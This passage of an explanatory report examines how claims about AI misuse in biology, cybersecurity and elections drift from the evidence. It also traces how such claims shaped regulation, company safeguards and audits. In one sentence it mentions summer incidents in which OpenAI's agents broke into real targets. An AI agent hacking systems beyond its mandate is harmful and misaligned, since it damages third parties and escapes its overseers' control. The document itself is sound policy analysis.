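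Headlines can also present predictions as news. OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025) lists a December 2025 story headlined "AI Takes Center Stage as the Major Threat to Cybersecurity in 2026". The OECD's monitor classed it as a hazard rather than an incident because the article was a forecast and reported no actual harm.

Claims can drift from the evidence without anyone acting in bad faith. Jetelina, who was wary enough of hype to ask about marketing, introduced Anthropic's five biology cases by writing that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm". Anthropic had written that it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm. Jetelina's article is otherwise careful, and stresses that the work would still need a physical laboratory. It left out the qualification about intent, probably because five complicated cases had to fit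 into five short lines.

### Errors that make AI look weaker

Two common mistakes push claims in the other direction. One is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Cautious statistical statements make dull headlines and clumsy sentences, so people shorten them, as they did with the Active Site trial and the Alan Turing Institute's work on elections.

The other mistake is to treat an old result as current, which is easy to do when companies release models faster than researchers can finish trials. Because models usually improve, an old result tends to understate what AI can do, but it can overstate the danger if the company has since strengthened its safeguards, as Amazon did.

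Anyone who cites RAND's small 2024 trial today as evidence that AI gives attackers no help makes both mistakes at once.

### Secrecy and repetition

Some of the best evidence about misuse is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold details of its 2023 biology study, of unfixed software flaws and of the institutions in its five biology cases. But when outsiders can't see the evidence, a company faces few consequences for overstating it, and readers fall back on what they already believed. Readers inclined to worry imagine that the withheld evidence is worse than what was published, while sceptics assume there is none.

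Secrecy therefore makes people disagree more, but it doesn't push them all in the same direction. Letting trusted outsiders examine the material helps, provided they can publish conclusions the company dislikes. The British tests of Mythos were useful for this reason.

When evidence is missing, people rely on what they hear repeated. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a 1999 article by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how this works. People judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each mention of a danger makes it seem more plausible, and people who find it plausible mention it again. Some repeat it because they assume others know more than they do, while others go along because doubting a popular fear, or sharing an unpopular one, could damage their reputation. The article also describes activists who understand this process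 and try to start it.

Their article presents a theory and supports it with case histories, such as the panic over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. It doesn't measure how much of any belief comes from repetition. Experiments support one part of the theory. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that students rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after seeing them in earlier sessions, whether or not the statements were true.

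Repetition misleads most when copies look like independent confirmation. Suppose one good source should double a reader's odds that a claim is true. Three independent sources would then multiply the odds by eight, but three that rely on the same experiment should still only double them. Newport's three sceptics about Mythos were an example, and they also show that a cascade can spread a reassuring claim. "AI drives 80% of ransomware" and "cheap models can do what Mythos does" spread in much the same way.

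### Questions to ask about a new claim

1. Is it about what a model can do, what people can do with its help, what they are doing already, or how much harm has resulted? Does the evidence concern the same thing?
2. Compared with what? An internet search, last year's model and no help at all will give very different answers.
3. If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of? If there is a multiple, what was the starting figure?
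4. How many attempts failed, and who chose the examples?
5. Which model was it, when was the test, and were the safeguards on?
6. If the study found no difference, how large a difference could it have missed?
7. Has anyone outside the organisation checked the result, and do the articles about it lead back to more than one source?
8. Would the person making the claim have said the same thing if the evidence had come out the other way?

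## How mistaken beliefs affect regulation and safety work

Claims about AI misuse have influenced laws, company safeguards and at least one urgent meeting of bankers. In a few cases, decision-makers said publicly which claim or event had prompted their decision. More often, a decision followed a warning and commentators assumed the warning had caused it.

### The 2023 executive order

When President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the public evidence on chatbots and biological weapons consisted mainly of a classroom exercise without a control group and Amodei's summary of unpublished tests. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also directed agencies to evaluate whether AI could make biological weapons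 easier to develop, and to set standards for screening DNA orders.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) write in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that media reports, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, had "evolved into policy and governance attention and activity". The news stories and rules they cite show that the coverage came first, but not that it caused the rules. US officials had worried about engineered viruses long before ChatGPT, so it is plausible but unproven that the 2023 warnings influenced the order.

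The order was more restrained than the warnings. Most of its biology provisions were requests for information, and DNA screening would also hinder attackers who didn't use AI. Requiring tests can be reasonable even if the warning behind them is exaggerated, because people need tests to find that out.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the testing that began under Biden continued. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a federal centre still has voluntary agreements to test leading companies' models before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

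### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to adopt plans to prevent mass-casualty weapons and very damaging cyberattacks, and would have let the state sue developers that did not. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

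Newsom's official reasons for the veto included the argument that the evidence was thin, though that argument may not have been decisive. He also objected that the bill ignored smaller models, and he agreed with its sponsor that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. AI companies had also lobbied hard against the bill.

The Lofgren letter was accurate about past harm, since nobody had built a weapon with a chatbot's help. But the bill was meant to prevent future harm, so evidence about what models could do and how fast they were improving was more relevant. Less than eight months after the veto, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give novices serious help with such weapons.

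Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment. That September, he signed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't include SB 1047's outside audits. The bill's sponsor said it drew on the academics' report, so this is one of the few documented cases of a review of evidence influencing a law.

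### Laws against election deepfakes

California's rules on election deepfakes have an even clearer link to a specific event. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared the parody video of Kamala Harris described earlier. Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. In September he signed one law against distributing deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block it.

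The video's creator sued, and within about two weeks a federal judge blocked most of the distribution law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 the same judge struck down both laws, ruling that the distribution law violated free speech and the platform law conflicted with federal law.

The judge did not have to decide whether deepfakes change votes, but better evidence might have led to a narrower law. Kapoor and Narayanan later found that half of the 78 election deepfakes they examined were not meant to deceive, so a broad ban was likely to cover parody. Most states have instead chosen disclosure rules, which restrict less speech.

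Warnings about chatbots can't explain all of these laws. Texas and California passed their first ones in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

### Safeguards for a risk that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out this ability as it had for earlier models, but it didn't say that Opus 4 had it. One reason was that novices using Opus 4 had written much higher-scoring plans in Anthropic's trial.

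The new safeguards included conversation filters for a narrow set of weapons topics and better protection against theft of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

These companies require evidence that a model is safe before they release it with only ordinary safeguards. If Anthropic had waited for a test to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, it would have released the model without stronger ones. The Active Site trial, whose participants could use Opus 4 without its filters, later found no large benefit for novices in the laboratory. That doesn't make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the results came out nine months after the release and were still compatible with AI doubling the success rate.

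### Official reactions to Mythos

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview clearly influenced US officials. On 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about it in person. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* says five systemically important banks took part. Anonymous sources told reporters about the meeting, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirming it on television.

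U.S. officials summoned bank CEOs to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model before the British AI Security Institute had published any test of it. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the purpose was to make sure banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, and that many of the executives were already in town for another meeting. The banks would therefore have lost little if Mythos had turned out to be ordinary. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and other agencies also began urgent discussions, according to *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

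It is less clear how much Mythos influenced the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

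Tom's Hardware wrote that it was "clear" the order was a response to Mythos and other powerful models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, argues that concerns about Mythos did "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". Both could be right, because Mythos may have prompted the order without shaping its contents. The industry apparently influenced the contents, since CIO Dive reports that Trump had scrapped a previous version two weeks earlier, after companies objected.

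Commentators also disagreed about how much the order did. Law firm Arnold & Porter's blog post *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. That is compatible with CSIS's view that the step was small. PPC Land wrote that the framework "closely mirrors" the Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked. The resemblance is loose, because Biden's order required companies to report, while Trump's only invites them to take part.

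### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main rule |
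|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

Lawmakers introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July to set uniform national standards and avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and its Republican co-author has not formally joined it.

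Misuse was only part of the reason for this change. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to pass binding standards, citing whistleblowers and the summer's incidents involving AI agents. Those incidents, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, showed that agents could hack real targets, but they were not misuse. None came close to a catastrophe, so the groups went further than the incidents justified when they wrote that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI poses substantial catastrophic risks.

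Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. Legislators therefore need to write rules for models much stronger than the ones they have evidence about.

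### How much evidence should policy need?

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics argued in a 2024 article that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before committing to a costly policy. The article also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, arguing that governments should keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk.

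Peppin and colleagues made the most detailed case that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They reviewed four studies of chatbots and attack planning. One had no comparison group that used only the internet, and the other three all used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. None examined whether better information would help someone complete the later steps of an attack.

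This was a fair criticism of the claims made in 2023. But the review also stated that access to current chatbots "does not meaningfully increase" the risk. The trials were too small to establish that. It described every study with an internet comparison as finding a "non-significant increase", though its table listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Later trials have found large gains on written biology tasks, so anyone citing the review today would need to say that it dates from December 2024.

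Casper and colleagues worry about officials demanding strong evidence before they act. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore never get it, because it hasn't required anyone to produce it.

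Casper and colleagues base their solution on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require disclosure sooner. They list 15 evidence-gathering measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

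They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Those ties should have been disclosed, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by the mid-1960s the industry was denying strong scientific evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas in 2024 the evidence on AI and biological weapons was thin.

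The two positions are largely compatible. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the Peppin review, and a person can consistently believe that the evidence is weak and that governments should require companies to produce more. The main disagreement is about how much harm such requirements could do. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which seems right if a few large companies only have to fill in a form. It is less obviously true of mandatory tests. Peppin and colleagues warn against requiring assessments that lack rigour, and a bad test could reassure officials about a dangerous model.

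Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Their report deliberately recommends no policy. One way to handle the dilemma is to ask whether the disputed evidence would change the decision on each measure.

### When a better estimate changes the decision

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, who later helped run the Active Site trial, tried to turn test results into estimates of risk. Righetti considers an AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. The median estimates of 11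 reviewers rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. No trial has shown that AI can do this, so the estimates are for a hypothetical AI.

Suppose that such an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and that a safeguard would remove half of the risk that AI adds. If *r* is the added risk per year and *C* is the safeguard's yearly cost, including any useful research it blocks, the safeguard is worth having if:

*r* × 0.5 × $1 trillion > *C*

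The reviewers' increase of 0.5 percentage points can serve as a high estimate of *r*, and a sceptic's figure of 0.005 points, a hundredth of that, as a low one. The safeguard would prevent an average of $2.5 billion of damage a year on the high estimate and $25 million on the low one. The costs below are invented.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Low estimate of risk | High estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
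| Filter for a few weapons topics | $10 million | Pays | Pays |
| Long review before every release | $500 million | Does not pay | Pays |
| Ban on all biology questions | $10 billion | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The sceptic's and the reviewers' risk estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both should support the filter and reject the ban. Their disagreement matters only for the review, which is worth doing if AI adds more than 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Public disagreement about whether the risk is "real" therefore need not affect the choice of some safeguards.

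The same example can be used to estimate the value of better evidence. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely would expect the review to prevent about $1.26 billion of damage a year, so they would adopt it. If the low estimate was correct, adopting the review would cause a net loss of $475 million a year. There is a 50% chance of this, so learning in advance which estimate was correct would be worth nearly $240 million a year. No single trial could settle the question, but in this example even a 1% chance of settling it would justify the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost.

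The formula leaves out any protection against attackers who don't use AI. That protection could make DNA screening worthwhile even if AI adds no risk.

### What each error costs

Overestimating a risk can hinder legitimate research. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Anthropic withholds protein design and other biology research abilities from general users of its most capable model, although Claude had just designed proteins that could help develop drugs. Owens also describes nine measures from a RAND report, including limits on sensitive biological data. The report's lead author suggested giving legitimate scientists tiered access, because restricting public data could slow science. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much useful work such limits prevent, and the risk itself is about as poorly measured.

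Restrictions can also miss the models that matter most. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Filters on a company's chatbot don't affect these tools. Peppin and colleagues recommend paying more attention to specialised tools and less to general-purpose models.

Exaggeration can also misdirect security budgets. A company that believed AI drove 80% of ransomware might buy an AI defence product before fixing more basic weaknesses, such as stolen passwords. No organisation is known to have made that mistake because of the MIT Sloan paper, so this harm is only presumed. After Mythos, Stephenson Harwood sensibly advised clients to install software updates promptly, control access and watch their networks, all of which help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

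A warning that proves too strong may also make people less willing to believe the next one. In 2019 OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, then released it in full later that year without obvious disaster. According to Stephenson Harwood, some critics of the Mythos announcement cited GPT-2 as a reason for doubt. Mythos Preview turned out to be a real advance, so the comparison was misleading. GPT-2 may not have caused their doubt, though, because they may have already distrusted Anthropic and picked a convenient example.

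Underestimating a risk usually delays safeguards. Righetti, writing for METR, notes that filters for weapons topics probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts work only after a trial shows danger must either delay its next model or release it with barely tested filters. Starting early also gives the company time to reduce how often the filters block innocent scientific questions.

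Underestimating misuse is harder to correct than overestimating it. A company can loosen an overcautious filter within days, but it can't take back an open-weight model or undo an attack. This is a reason for caution when a safeguard is cheap and easy to reverse, but a weaker reason for expensive laws, which can also be hard to reverse.

### Has catastrophe crowded out fraud and sexual images?

Fraud and fake sexual images already hurt many people, while an AI-assisted pandemic has never happened. If warnings about biological and cyber catastrophe take money, staff or political effort away from work against fraud and fake images, they also do harm, even when they are accurate.

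There is little evidence on how mistaken beliefs about AI misuse affect regulation and safety work. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines measured individuals' concern, not budgets. No published study seems to have compared what governments or companies spend on countering each kind of misuse, or tested whether more spending on one has meant less for another.

There are some signs that regulation and safety work focus more on catastrophic risks. The federal testing that Davis Wright Tremaine describes concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping topics from the 2025 edition such as bias and privacy, but they kept scams and intimate images. Good data on these harms may be lacking because they have been neglected, or because they are hard to count.

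In May 2025 the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI and biological weapons. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, whose topics include child sexual abuse images.

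These examples are evidence against the claim that fear of catastrophe has pushed everyday harms off the agenda altogether. It may still have diverted some research funding or company staff, since the few specialists who work on catastrophic risks might otherwise have worked on fraud. Companies could help show whether this has happened by publishing how many people work on each type of misuse.

### Getting better evidence before the next decision

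Several of these decisions came before the evidence that would have helped most. Righetti proposes running large trials twice a year, which would shorten that gap. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model is fairly cheap once researchers have recruited participants, and companies could share the cost. If the risks became urgent, researchers could run a trial continuously, recruiting new participants to test each model as it comes out.

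Trials are more useful when people record their predictions first, as forecasters did for the Active Site trial, because they can't claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened. Governments and companies could also record beforehand how they will respond to the results. For example, a company might commit to stricter safeguards if a trial shows that AI raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, and to looser ones if two trials in a row rule out a gain of five points. People who want stricter safeguards and people who want looser ones would then have to argue about the thresholds before they knew which side the results would favour.

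Many companies already make commitments of the first type, promising to strengthen safeguards if a model shows a dangerous ability. Few promise to relax safeguards when the evidence is reassuring, which may be one reason critics see the process as biased towards alarm. A more basic weakness is that companies choose their own thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established way for anyone else to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

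Outside evaluators could provide that check. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies agreed with the White House on 30 September 2026 on independent audits and stronger internal controls. They are to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is voluntary. Two weeks earlier, ARI had argued in its letter that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be mandatory.

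The terms of the audits will determine whether they improve public claims. Casper and colleagues propose that evaluators report their access, methods and findings. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor and can block the report, readers will have little more to rely on than the company's own claims.
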